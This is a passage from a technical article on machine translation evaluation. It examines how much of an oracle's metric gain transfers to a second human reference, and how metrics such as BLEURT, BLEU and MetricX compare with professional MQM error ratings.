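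#### Does the share stay constant?

The normal model predicts the same transfer ratio at every pool size. The table matches this prediction up to 256 candidates, with ratios of 32% or 33%, but the ratio falls for larger pools. Going from 256 candidates to 4,096 adds 4.0 points to the optimal oracle and only 0.7 to the round-robin oracle, so less than a fifth of the extra gain transfers. Rounding in the published scores can't explain the drop.

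This could be the effect suspected earlier, where a large pool keeps supplying closer matches to the reference after it has stopped supplying better translations. But the candidates here come from a ranked list, not random draws. A longer list adds translations that the system ranked lower, which are probably worse on average but still offer new wordings that could match the references. This violates the model's assumption that the thousandth candidate is as good as the first, on average. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the ratio would also fall for pools of independent samples.

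#### Two effects in one ratio

These ratios also mix two effects. The optimal oracle selects with four references and the round-robin oracle with only one. The round-robin oracle therefore gains less both because its winners are scored against references that weren't used to select them and because one reference is a worse guide to quality than four. A clean test would keep the selection the same and change only the evaluation.

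The model from the previous section gives an idea of how much this matters, if we treat a score against several references as the average of the separate scores. (BLEU doesn't work quite like that.) Averaging over four references divides the reference-specific variance by four. The optimal oracle then gains $k(N)\sqrt{q+m+f/4}$, and the round-robin oracle gains $k(N)(q+m)/\sqrt{q+m+f}$. Dividing gives

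$$\sqrt{\frac{q+m}{q+m+f}\cdot\frac{q+m}{q+m+f/4}}.$$

The first fraction is the transfer ratio of a clean test with one selection reference, and the second is the ratio with four. The published ratio is their geometric mean, so 32% corresponds to about 20% with one reference and 50% with four. The table therefore probably overstates the transfer ratio for selection by a single reference, the usual case today, and understates it for selection by four. The formula doesn't include pool size, so mixing the two effects doesn't explain why the ratio falls in large pools.

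### Two references and a learned metric

Freitag and colleagues ran the clean version of this test on their English–German pools of 1,000 samples, using BLEURT 0.2. Their test set had two references, C and D. Microsoft and Google paid for these after the two original references turned out to have problems (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021, *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*). Professional translators gave C and D 0.48 and 0.52 penalty points per segment, the two best results of any human or machine translation in that evaluation.

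Under BLEURT 0.2, each reference scores 0.963 against itself but only about 0.76 against the other, even though the metric should be fairly tolerant of different wordings. Its training data included pairs of alternative human translations of the same sentence, as well as exact copies and random pairs.

| Output | Scored against C | Scored against D | Average against the system's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
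| Chosen with C | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Chosen with D | 0.779 | 0.828 | 0.711 |
| Chosen with C and D | 0.810 | 0.815 | 0.719 |
| MBR decoding | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.739 |

Under reference C, the C-chosen output scores 0.827 and the D-chosen output 0.779, a premium of 0.048. Under D the premium is 0.054, so the average is 0.051. The two references give about the same level of scores, since the MBR output scores 0.790 against one and 0.789 against the other. Comparing along the rows would therefore have introduced little error here, but there was no way to know that before running the test.

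Beam search scores 0.716 against C, so the same-reference gain is 0.111, the cross-reference gain is 0.063, and the transfer ratio is 57%. Nearly half of the oracle's improvement over beam search disappears when another competent translator supplies the selection reference. The paper gives no beam search score against D, so we can't calculate the ratio in the other direction, but it would be 52% if beam search also scored 0.716 against D.

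The 57% is about twice the 29% from the Chinese–English test, which had a similar number of candidates. The real difference is probably larger, because selecting with four references raised the 29%. The metric probably explains part of the difference, since BLEU scores depend much more on the translator's exact words. *References Matter* (2025) found the same contrast in summarization when it ranked systems with two different sets of human summaries. The two BLEU rankings were weakly to moderately correlated, while the BLEURT rankings were the most stable. But the two translation tests also differ in languages, systems and how their pools were built, so they don't isolate the effect of the metric.

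A score can pass this test and still be inaccurate. Against C, the output chosen with D scores 0.779 and the human translation D scores 0.756. Yet professional raters found far fewer errors in D than in any machine output they rated. BLEURT seems to overrate the machine winners under both references, which is metric error.

The choice between the two references can also change how systems rank, even though both are almost equally accurate translations. Freitag, Rei and colleagues used each to rank competing translation systems with 13 metrics. On average, the metrics agreed with professional raters on 86% of system pairs with C and 78% with D. BLEU fell from 90% to 69%, but a newer version of BLEURT fell only from 85% to 81%. The difference between the references, which they couldn't explain, is a good reason to run the swap in both directions, since the result from a single direction may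 depend on an unnoticed peculiarity of one reference.

### Ranks instead of scores

The transfer ratio depends on the metric's scale and on the baseline. Freitag and colleagues also report a test that depends on neither. For each sentence, they ranked the 1,000 candidates by their scores against C and found the rank of an output chosen another way. The output chosen using C always ranks first, and an output chosen at random would have a median rank of about 500.

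| Output | 5th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 13 | 78 | 181 | 355 | 717 |
| Chosen with D | 1 | 4 | 18 | 78 | 327 |
| MBR decoding | 1 | 3 | 8 | 26 | 105 |

(MAP stands for maximum a posteriori. It is the paper's name for the translation to which the model gives the highest probability, as approximated by beam search.)

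For half of the sentences, the D-chosen output ranks in the top 18 of 1,000 under C. Two translators working separately therefore agree quite well on which candidates belong near the top, though they seldom agree on the best one. But for one sentence in twenty, the D-chosen output ranks 327th or lower under C, well below the typical MAP output.

We can turn these ranks into a rough transfer ratio with a random candidate as the baseline. In a normal distribution, the 18th of 1,000 candidates is about 2.1 standard deviations above the average and the best is about 3.24 above it, so the ratio is 2.1/3.24, or 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.75 for MBR decoding and 0.28 for the MAP output. The 0.65 is higher than the 57% measured against beam search, as expected, because beam search already scores better than a random candidate.

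The normal model doesn't fit the rest of the row. If the correlation were 0.65 in every pool, the D-chosen output should rank 58th or lower for a quarter of the sentences, and about 210th or lower for one in twenty. The actual ranks are 78th and 327th, probably because the correlation differs between sentences. Both references will lead to the same candidate if a sentence can be translated in only one way, but if there are several quite different translations, the choice made with one reference may have little value under the other. An average transfer ratio hides this variation, so it's a poor guide to whether a particular winner is good.

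Ranks don't show how far apart the candidates' scores are. The 1st and 18th candidates may be almost equal in a pool of similar translations and far apart in a varied one. A program that reports ranks also needs a rule for ties between duplicates.

### Why MBR decoding beats a human reference

Surprisingly, MBR decoding, which uses no human translation, scores higher in both tables than selection against a human reference. Against D, the MBR output scores 0.789 and the C-chosen output 0.774. Against C, the MBR output scores 0.790 and the D-chosen output 0.779.

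In the invented example about the cancelled appointment, selecting with reference B gives candidate 2, which scores 0.77 against reference A. MBR decoding gives candidate 3, the compromise between the other decent translations, which scores 0.83 against A. MBR decoding averages over many samples, so it favors common choices, which another translator is more likely to have made too.

In the model, averaging over $n$ independent references leaves a reference-specific variance of $f/n$, which is negligible for 1,000 samples. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) similarly prove in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that, under certain assumptions, the MBR choice approaches the best possible one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Much of the benefit comes from the first few references. In the English–German experiments, MBR decoding with only five pseudo-references per sentence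 was already far ahead of beam search.

MBR decoding loses accuracy about what human translators write because its pseudo-references come from the system. Any habit of the system's that human translators don't share will influence every choice, and more samples won't help. The last column of the BLEURT table gives a sense of how far the system's translations are from human ones. The MBR output averages 0.739 against the system's own samples, while the two human translations average 0.680 and 0.677, less than any of the selected outputs. A single human reference doesn't have this bias, but it is only one draw from all the translations that people might write.

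For this system, the variation between translators did more damage than the difference between machine and human translations, but the reverse could be true for a weaker system. When Freitag and colleagues repeated MBR decoding with a translation model a quarter of the size, MBR's lead over beam search shrank from 0.074 to 0.008. They didn't run the oracle on that model, but a human reference might well have been the better guide there.

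#### How much room is left

Earlier, a comparison of MBR decoding with the same-reference oracle suggested that MBR had achieved two thirds of the possible gain. With the swap test we can make a better estimate. Imagine a selector that knows each candidate's average BLEURT score over all the translations people might write. In the model it gains $k(N)\sqrt{q+m}$, which is the geometric mean of the same-reference gain and the cross-reference gain. Gains of 0.111 and 0.063 give 0.084, so this ideal selector would score about 0.80 against C. (The result barely depends on the baseline. Lowering the baseline by 0.05 changes it from 0.800 to 0.801.)

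The output chosen with both references provides a check on the model. If we assume that the program picked the candidate with the best average over C and D, and again that beam search scores 0.716 against both, the same reasoning predicts a score of about 0.814 against either reference. The measured scores are 0.810 and 0.815.

On this estimate, MBR decoding had already achieved 0.074 of an available 0.084, or nearly 90%, and most of the apparent gap to the oracle could not be closed. This applies only to BLEURT scores, and a selector that avoided BLEURT's errors could produce better translations than this ideal one while scoring lower.

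### Repeating the test with current metrics

No one seems to have published a repeat of the swap test in 2025 or 2026, with current metrics or on newer test sets. Researchers still compute oracles, but with one reference. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) include one as an upper bound for their methods, with 256 candidates per sentence from the English–German test set of WMT 2022. They select separately for each metric. Their COMET oracle scores 85.8, against 75.1 for the baseline and 83.1 for MBR decoding. Their BLEU oracle scores 41.9, against 23.2 and 24.1. If these oracle scores are the real upper limits, MBR decoding achieves 75% of the possible gain in COMET and 5% of the possible gain in BLEU. But if BLEU gains transfer as badly as they did for Och and colleagues, no selector can achieve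 most of the 18.7 points between the baseline and the BLEU oracle.

*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) studies how to mark the errors in a translation. Its oracle picks, from 256 machine annotations, the one closest to a human annotation. The paper warns that the oracle's score is probably an optimistic bound because it "overfits to one annotator", and leaves a version with several annotators to future work.

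A first replication would take little compute. Freitag and colleagues released all their candidates, so anyone could rescore the same pools with COMET or MetricX. Scoring 1,000 candidates for each of 1,002 sentences against two references would produce about two million scores.

A test on newer translations would be harder to interpret, because references are no longer reliably better than the candidates. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed the WMT evaluations in which professionals marked errors in both the references and the machine output. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. The English–German sets from 2022 and 2024 each have two references rated this way, so either set would suit a swap test. The 2022 references ranked 1st and 3rd of 16 translations, but the 2024 references ranked only 6th and 9th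 of 19.

If a reference contains a mistake, a metric may give higher scores to candidates that repeat it. A candidate that wins this way would lose its advantage when scored against a second reference without the mistake, which would lower the transfer ratio. If both translators made the same mistake, the swap test would count that advantage as a real gain.

It's hard to guess whether the ratio would be higher or lower today. Candidates from a current system probably differ less in quality than those from a 2021 system, so more of the variation in their scores should come from wording, which should lower the ratio. But newer learned metrics may depend less on the reference's exact wording, which would raise it.

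## Choosing the baseline, the second reference and the error bars

In the English–German swap test, the transfer ratio was 57% with beam search as the baseline. Other baselines give very different ratios with the same pools and references, and a different second reference would also change the ratio.

### The baseline

Freitag and colleagues give scores against reference C for beam search and MBR decoding, but not for a random candidate. The table uses an assumed score for a random candidate, 0.05 below beam search.

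| Baseline | Score against C | Same-reference gain | Cross-reference gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate (assumed) | 0.666 | 0.161 | 0.113 | 70% |
| Beam search | 0.716 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 57% |
| MBR decoding | 0.790 | 0.037 | −0.011 | −30% |

The winners are the same in every row, so the ratio changes only because the baseline does. With MBR decoding as the baseline, the ratio is negative because the output chosen with D scores lower against C than the MBR output does.

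A random candidate is the baseline that best fits the theory, and it requires no extra outputs because its expected score is the pool's average. But deployed systems don't usually return random samples, so measuring how much selection would improve a real product requires comparing the winners with the output users get now. That output usually comes from beam search or from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at every step.

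These two kinds of baseline can have very different scores. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports an oracle with 30 unrestricted samples per sentence, scored with METEOR, a word-matching metric that also accepts synonyms. On English–German news, the oracle scores 35.7, a random sample 20.5 and beam search 34.9. The oracle gains 15.2 points over the random sample but 0.8 over beam search, and it needs 15 to 25 samples to match beam search. For English–Nepali, the gains are 6.4 and 5.7 points, so the choice of baseline hardly matters.

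A fixed baseline such as beam search also makes the ratio change with pool size, even if the normal model is exactly right. In the earlier numerical example, the ratio was 60% for every N. The beam search output had a median rank of 181 in 1,000, which is about 0.9 standard deviations above the average candidate, or 0.09 in that example. Subtracting 0.09 from both gains gives ratios of 18% for 16 candidates, 37% for 100 and 44% for 1,000. With 4 candidates the cross-reference gain is negative. So anyone who wants to know whether the ratio falls in large pools should use a random candidate as the baseline. (Och and colleagues used the system's first choice, which if anything should have made their ratios rise with longer lists. They fell anyway.)

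The best settings for a pool of outputs may differ from the best settings for a single output. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) varied guidance, the setting that controls how strongly an image generator follows its prompt. On 87 prompts set aside for choosing such settings, a single image was correct 45.3% of the time at a guidance of 7 and 39.6% at 2.5. But a perfect selector with 32 images found a correct one for 78.2% of prompts at 2.5, compared with 75.9% at 7. The gain at 2.5 is 38.6 points over a random image from the same pool, but only 32.9 over a single image at 7. The second figure is more useful in practice, because someone generating only one image would use the setting that works best for one.

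### What makes a good second reference

The swap test assumes that two people translated the same sentence independently. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, describe how to commission such a translation. They split an English–German test set among 10 professional linguists and banned dictionaries, translation memories and machine translation. The translation software blocked copying from the source and pasting into the translation. They shuffled the sentences so that several linguists worked on each document and no one person's habits dominated it.

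Even independent translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the source, a style known as translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell found that the most frequent four-token match between the winning system and the usual reference, with 28 occurrences, was the German for ", he said." A candidate that gains from this style gains under both references, so the swap test counts its advantage as real. The transfer ratio is therefore somewhat too high as a guide to quality, even with a well-made second reference.

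#### Post-edited machine translation

Correcting a machine translation is cheaper than translating from scratch, but the result stays close to the machine's wording. Suppose the second reference is a corrected version of the tested system's own beam search output. Selecting with it will return candidates close to that output, which gain little over the beam search baseline when scored against the first reference. In the other column, beam search gets an unfairly high score. Both effects make the ratio too low. If both references are corrections of the same machine translation, they share its wording and the ratio is too high.

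Post-edits keep this resemblance for years. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) found that corrections of an older system's output were unsuitable as references for a newer system. A good translation in a more conversational style lost BLEU points because it differed from the correction.

The damage depends on the metric. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) imitated post-edits with machine translations in which professionals had found no errors, such as one with "an der frischen Luft" ("in the fresh air") where the human translator wrote "im Freien" ("outdoors"). BLEU's share of correctly ranked system pairs fell from 73.8% with human references to 64.7% with these, while COMET's fell only from 69.3% to 68.5%. But the references always came from systems outside the pair being compared, so the experiment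 doesn't test the worst case, where the reference comes from the system under test.

#### Paraphrases

A paraphrase of reference A keeps A's reading of the source, including any mistakes or omissions. Candidates that share those mistakes will score well against both references, which raises the ratio.

The effect of the wording depends on how much the paraphraser changes. When Freitag, Grangier and Caswell first asked linguists to paraphrase 100 sentences, the linguists made only minor changes, and the metric scores barely moved. A second reference like that would give a ratio near 100%, and we would learn almost nothing from it. When the researchers then asked for as many changes as possible, the best system's BLEU score fell from 43.6 to 15.1, and the remaining matches were often names, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

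Those heavy paraphrases ranked whole systems better than the originals had, but they aren't good for a swap test. They leave so few matches per sentence that BLEU provides little basis for choosing among similar candidates, and the ratio will probably be too low. The ratio would measure the distance between ordinary and deliberately unusual wording, which is greater than the usual distance between two translators.

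#### Poor translations

A careless second reference adds errors unrelated to the candidates' quality, which lowers the correlation between the two sets of scores and therefore the ratio. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* compares four human translations of an English–Czech news test. Averaged over six metrics, agreement with human ratings (where 1 is perfect) was 0.129 with the worst translation and 0.154 with the best-performing one. The worst one also appears to consist largely of post-edits of a competing system, so the comparison can't separate the effect of low quality from that of post-editing. For the 2022 version of COMET, agreement varied little across the four references, from 0.189 to 0.195.

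A more expensive reference isn't always better. Translation scholars produced the most expensive of the four translations, but it came second because they had restructured so many sentences. A cheaper improvement is to have a professional correct an existing human translation, which raised the average agreement by 0.025 for the worst reference and 0.002 for the scholars' one. Someone should also rate the second reference before using it. In the German–English test by Freitag and colleagues, one professional reference contained critical errors and got 0.447 penalty points per sentence, worse than the 0.345 for beam search.

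### If there is only one reference

The best option is to commission a second translation for a random sample of the inputs. The candidate pools already exist, and the ratio comes from averages, so a few hundred sentences give a valid estimate, though with a wider error bar than the full set would. Different translators can handle different sentences. In the English–Czech study, mixing references from different vendors didn't harm any metric.

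A machine can also supply the missing reference. *LLMs Are Not Scorers* (2025) has a language model write one, then measures how close the candidate is to it in meaning. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built references for 16 language pairs in the 2026 WMT competition, including ten pairs that had no human references. They had seven models translate every document, most with several prompts, and used QE metrics to pick the best candidate.

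The first version of this selector chose 154 documents that a language identifier classified as being in the wrong language. Of the 198 English–Kazakh documents, 54 were in the wrong language, 51 of them in Russian. The metrics gave high scores to fluent text even when it was in the wrong language. A penalty based on the language identifier fixed this. Where the selector had kept a candidate from one of the most advanced models, human raters later found the references about as good as the strongest competing systems. Elsewhere, the references scored up to 17 points lower.

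But even a flawless machine reference can't show how much two human translators differ, which the swap test is supposed to measure. It can also make the transfer ratio look higher than it is. MBR decoding, which selects with machine references only, achieved 67% of the oracle's gain against C, compared with 57% for selection with a second human translation. MBR decoding did better partly because it averages over 1,000 samples. A researcher who had only C might mistake the 67% for a transfer ratio and underestimate the bias.

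### A curve over pool size

With N scored candidates per input, we can calculate the expected result for every smaller pool size n exactly, so we don't need to sample a new pool for each size. Coste, Anwar and colleagues give the derivation in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and credit the method to *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions with a web browser.

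Sort the candidates by selection score, lowest first, and imagine drawing n of them at random. The candidate of rank $i$ wins if it is in the draw and the other $n-1$ all come from the $i-1$ candidates below it. There are $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ such draws out of $\binom{N}{n}$, so the expected score of the winner is

$$\hat S(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, s_{(i)},$$

where $s_{(i)}$ is the score of the candidate of rank $i$. The same weights work for the selection score and the evaluation score, because they only describe which candidate wins.

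For example, four candidates might have selection scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.82. Against the second reference, the same candidates might score 0.66, 0.64, 0.74 and 0.71.

| n | Weights | Selection score | Gain | Evaluation score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.718 | – | 0.688 | – |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.777 | 0.059 | 0.708 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.803 | 0.085 | 0.718 | 0.030 |
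| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.820 | 0.103 | 0.710 | 0.023 |

For n = 2, the evaluation score is 0.64/6 + 0.74 × 2/6 + 0.71 × 3/6 = 0.708. The row for n = 1 is the random baseline, so it doesn't need a separate calculation. The selection score rises with each added candidate, but the evaluation score peaks at n = 3 because the candidate with the highest selection score isn't the best one under the second reference. One input isn't enough to draw a conclusion from, so a real curve averages these results over the whole test set.

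The gains in the table keep the selection reference fixed. Keeping the evaluation reference fixed instead, as the swap test does, means sorting outputs by their scores against the second reference and averaging their scores against the first. For n = 2, this gives a gain of 0.031 compared with 0.059, a ratio of 52%. The corresponding ratio from the table's figures is 35%.

A few details matter in practice:

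- Candidates with equal selection scores should share their average evaluation score, which has the same effect as breaking ties at random.
- Duplicates should stay in the pool, since a translation that the system produces often really is more likely to turn up in a small sample.
- The binomial coefficients become enormous in large pools, so Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, calculated the weights with logarithms.
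- The formula assumes independent samples. It doesn't describe shorter versions of a ranked list like the one Och and colleagues used.

Averaging over all possible draws also removes noise. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, the exact result for the best of 16 images was 58.8% correct, while two estimates that each used a single random draw per prompt gave 58.0% and 57.0%. This advantage disappears as n approaches N, where only one draw is possible. A pool of 1,000 candidates therefore gives a steadier estimate for the best of 200 than for the best of 1,000.

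### Error bars

The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap. For a test set of 1,002 sentences, you draw 1,002 sentences at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. You then recalculate everything on this new set, repeat both steps a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap should resample inputs, not candidates. All 1,000 candidates for a sentence are scored against the same reference, so if the translator chose unusual words, every candidate's score is affected. Resampling candidates would not account for this shared effect. It would also distort the maximum, because about 37% of such resamples omit the best candidate.

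Each resample should keep all of a sentence's scores together, for every output and both references. A hard sentence then lowers the scores of the winner and the baseline together, so most of its effect cancels in the gain. The ratio should be calculated from the average gains in each resample. Averaging the ratios of single sentences doesn't work, because some sentences have a same-reference gain of almost zero.

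The average gain can also be too small to divide by. Suppose the premium is exactly 0.048 and the same-reference gain is uncertain by ±0.010. Over beam search, a gain of 0.101 to 0.121 gives a ratio between 52% and 60%. Over MBR decoding, a gain of 0.027 to 0.047 gives a ratio between −78% and −2%. Wang and colleagues, who study language models trained on imperfect scores, use a measure equal to one minus a ratio of this kind, and calculate it only if the denominator is at least 0.25 standard deviations. A swap test also needs a minimum denominator, fixed in advance. Below that minimum, reporting the two gains and the premium with their own intervals is better than reporting the ratio.

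The interval also depends on what we want to generalise to. In its main comparison, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* found a gap of 9.3 percentage points between two ways of producing images, with an interval from 5.7 to 12.8. When the bootstrap drew whole types of prompt instead of single prompts, the interval widened to between −3.9 and 23.3 points. Sentences from one news article similarly share a topic and often a translator, so resampling whole articles gives a better idea of what would happen on new articles. Resampling a test set can't show what would happen with a different pair of translators. Running the swap in both directions gives a hint, but two translators are a very small sample of the people who might have written the references.

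### BLEU needs extra care

All of this assumes that the test-set score is an average of sentence scores, which standard BLEU isn't. With BLEU, the best candidate for one sentence depends on which candidates are chosen for the others. For example, a short candidate incurs no length penalty if the other translations are long, but it does if they are short too.

Calculating BLEU separately for each sentence gives many decent translations a score of zero, the same as nonsense, because BLEU uses a geometric mean and these translations share no run of four words with the reference. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by adding one to the counts. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* objects that such smoothing biases the counts, so its experiments use METEOR, a metric that works for both single sentences and whole test sets.

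The difference can be as large as the effect under study. On German–English, MBR decoding with smoothed sentence BLEU beat beam search by 0.5 points in average sentence BLEU, but by only 0.2 points in standard BLEU. The simplest approach is to select and evaluate with average sentence BLEU and report standard BLEU next to it. A curve in standard BLEU can be approximated by applying the rank weights to each sentence's match counts and lengths, adding these up over the test set, and calculating BLEU from the totals. The approximation is close for a large test set. The totals must be recomputed for each bootstrap resample.

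## Checking the gain with other metrics and human judges

Scoring the winner against a second reference removes the part of its score that comes from matching one translator's wording, but the metric's own errors remain. Scoring it with a different metric can remove some of those errors. The table shows what each combination of metric and reference removes from the score of a winner that one metric selected with reference A.

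| | Evaluated with reference A | Evaluated with another reference |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | Nothing | Agreement with A's wording |
| Different metric | Errors that the second metric doesn't share | Agreement with A's wording, and errors that the second metric doesn't share |

If both metrics make the same error, it survives in all four cells, and only human judges can reveal it.

The earlier model can show how large the differences might be. For any evaluation score, the winner's expected gain is $k(N)/\sqrt{q+m+f}$ times the covariance between the selection and evaluation scores within a pool. Let $m_s$ be the covariance of the two metrics' errors, and $f_s$ the covariance of their reference-specific parts under reference A. The table continues the example with 100 candidates, $q = 0.004$, $m = 0.002$ and $f = 0.004$, and adds invented values of 0.001 for $m_s$ and 0.003 for $f_s$.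 It assumes both metrics use the same scale.

| Evaluation | Covariance | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric, same reference | $q+m+f$ | 0.251 |
| Different metric, same reference | $q+m_s+f_s$ | 0.201 |
| Same metric, different reference | $q+m$ | 0.150 |
| Different metric, different reference | $q+m_s$ | 0.125 |
| Human judges | $q$ | 0.100 |

Changing only the metric helps least here because $f_s$ is large. A large $f_s$ is probably realistic, because if reference A contains the word "appointment", a candidate that also contains it will get credit for it under nearly any metric that uses A.

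### A second metric with the same reference

The oracle in *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* shows how hard such results are to interpret. For each sentence, COMET picked the best of the competing systems' translations, of which there were between 2 and 14 depending on the language pair. The paper then scored the selected translations with BLEU and with chrF, which counts matching runs of characters instead of words. BLEU rose in all 21 translation directions, and chrF rose in all but one, where it was unchanged after rounding. For English–Japanese, BLEU rose from 27.6 for the best single system to 33.2 for the oracle.

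The paper concludes that BLEU and chrF mostly agree with COMET about which translations are better. That may be right, but all three metrics apparently used the same single reference, since the best German–English system scores 33.7 BLEU in the oracle comparison and 50.2 in the paper's main ranking, which used two. Some of the extra BLEU points could therefore come from wording that the chosen translations share with that reference.

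The paper also combined the same submissions by MBR decoding with COMET, a method that selects without a reference. This raised the COMET score in 16 of the 21 directions, but BLEU fell in ten of those 16. For English–Japanese, COMET rose by 4.5 points and BLEU fell by 0.6. Since a higher COMET score doesn't guarantee a higher BLEU score, the oracle's access to the reference probably explains part of its BLEU gain. It may not explain all of it, because the oracle's COMET gain was also much larger, at 17.5 points, and a human reference may have helped it find better translations. For the language pairs with two references, selecting with COMET on one and computing BLEU on the other could separate these explanations.

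### A matrix of metrics

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether evaluating with a different metric from the one used for selection is enough to make the evaluation trustworthy. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro for 14 language pairs. They then selected the best translations using one metric at a time, with MBR decoding if the metric needed a reference and QE reranking if it didn't. They scored each set of selected translations with every metric, using human references where the metric needed one.

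The winners were chosen without a human reference, so this isn't oracle selection, and selection gave them no special advantage in matching the evaluation reference. The results therefore correspond to the right-hand column of the first table. The table below shows five of the 14 metrics. XCOMET-XXL is a large member of the COMET family, and COMET-22 is the 2022 version of COMET. Lower scores are better for MetricX.

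| Selected by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

As in the swap test, scores should be compared within a column, because the metrics have different scales. Selecting with BLEURT raises the BLEURT score by 5.0 points over greedy decoding, while selecting with COMET-22 raises it by 0.8. Selecting with COMET-22 raises the COMET-22 score by 2.2 points, while selecting with BLEURT raises it by 0.3. So on each metric, selecting with the other one gives only about 15% of the gain from selecting with the metric itself.

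This 15% doesn't measure how much of either gain is real. COMET-22's mistakes in selection lower the BLEURT score of the outputs it picks, and any errors the two metrics share raise that score. Greedy decoding is also probably a stronger baseline than a random candidate, which lowers the percentage.

MetricX and XCOMET-XXL agree much more closely. When MetricX selects the outputs, their XCOMET-XXL score rises by 3.2 points, which is 42% of the gain from selecting with XCOMET-XXL itself. When XCOMET-XXL selects them, their MetricX score improves by 36% as much as it does when selecting with MetricX. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the metrics may both recognise good translations or both make the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

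#### What the human raters found

Kovacs and colleagues then had people rate 400 sentences in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Swahili and Hausa, and Chinese into English. The raters used MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), marking each error with its type and severity. Each error adds penalty points, so lower totals are better. The table gives average penalties over all six pairs.

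| Output | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| Selected by MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Selected by MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Selected by an ensemble | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| Human reference | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.80 |

Selecting outputs with MetricX more than halved the MetricX error score, but the raters gave the selected outputs slightly more penalty points than the greedy output (1.59 versus 1.52). That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large improvement seen in the MetricX score. The outputs selected with the QE version of MetricX were significantly worse than the greedy output.

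Results differed between language pairs, which the average doesn't show. When MetricX selected the translations, the penalty for English–Hindi fell from 0.95 to 0.70, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The penalty for Chinese–English rose significantly, from 2.56 to 3.15. Its fluency penalty fell from 0.42 to 0.28, while its accuracy penalty rose from 1.72 to 2.57. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding may prefer translations that read well but get the meaning wrong.

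To limit costs, they had human raters judge the winners of XCOMET-XXL and COMET-22 only in English–German and Chinese–English. Selection by XCOMET-XXL raised the penalty from 2.22 to 2.74 in the first pair and from 2.56 to 3.04 in the second, although only the second increase was significant. Selection by COMET-22 made little difference, with penalties of 2.07 and 2.65. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL each showed a clear gain for the other's winners, but the raters found none, so the two metrics were largely making the same mistakes, at least in these two pairs.

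The ensemble did better, with a penalty of 1.27, significantly lower than that of greedy decoding. It ranks the 128 candidates separately by each of several metrics and picks the one with the best average rank, so a candidate that one metric overrates needs to rank well on the others too to be picked.

An outside metric would not have revealed this difference. The ensemble's winners scored 85.2 on XCOMET-XXL, which wasn't part of the ensemble, and MetricX's winners scored 85.5. By this measure, the two sets were about equally good and both clearly better than greedy decoding, but the raters found a real improvement in only one.

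### How much of a BLEURT gain people notice

Freitag and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the English–German test set they used for the oracle. Professional translators who could see the surrounding document marked errors in the outputs. The penalty was 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. Metric scores in the table are against reference C.

| Output | BLEURT | BLEU | MQM penalty |
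|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation D | 0.756 | 31.5 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 0.716 | 34.3 | 2.030 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 0.790 | 25.4 | 1.661 |
| MBR decoding with YiSi | 0.716 | 34.2 | 2.445 |

(YiSi is a metric that compares words by their vectors in a language model, without training on human ratings.)

BLEURT scored the MBR output above the human translation, but the professionals gave the MBR output more than four times as many penalty points. Some of the gain was real, since the MBR output was significantly better than the beam search output. Major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7.

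BLEURT scores and penalty points have different units, but we can compare the two gains by expressing each as a share of the gap between beam search and the human translation. In BLEURT, MBR decoding improved on beam search by 0.074, which is 185% of the 0.040 gap. In penalty points, it improved by 0.37, which is 22% of the 1.64 gap. If we take this comparison literally, only about an eighth of the BLEURT gain was real.

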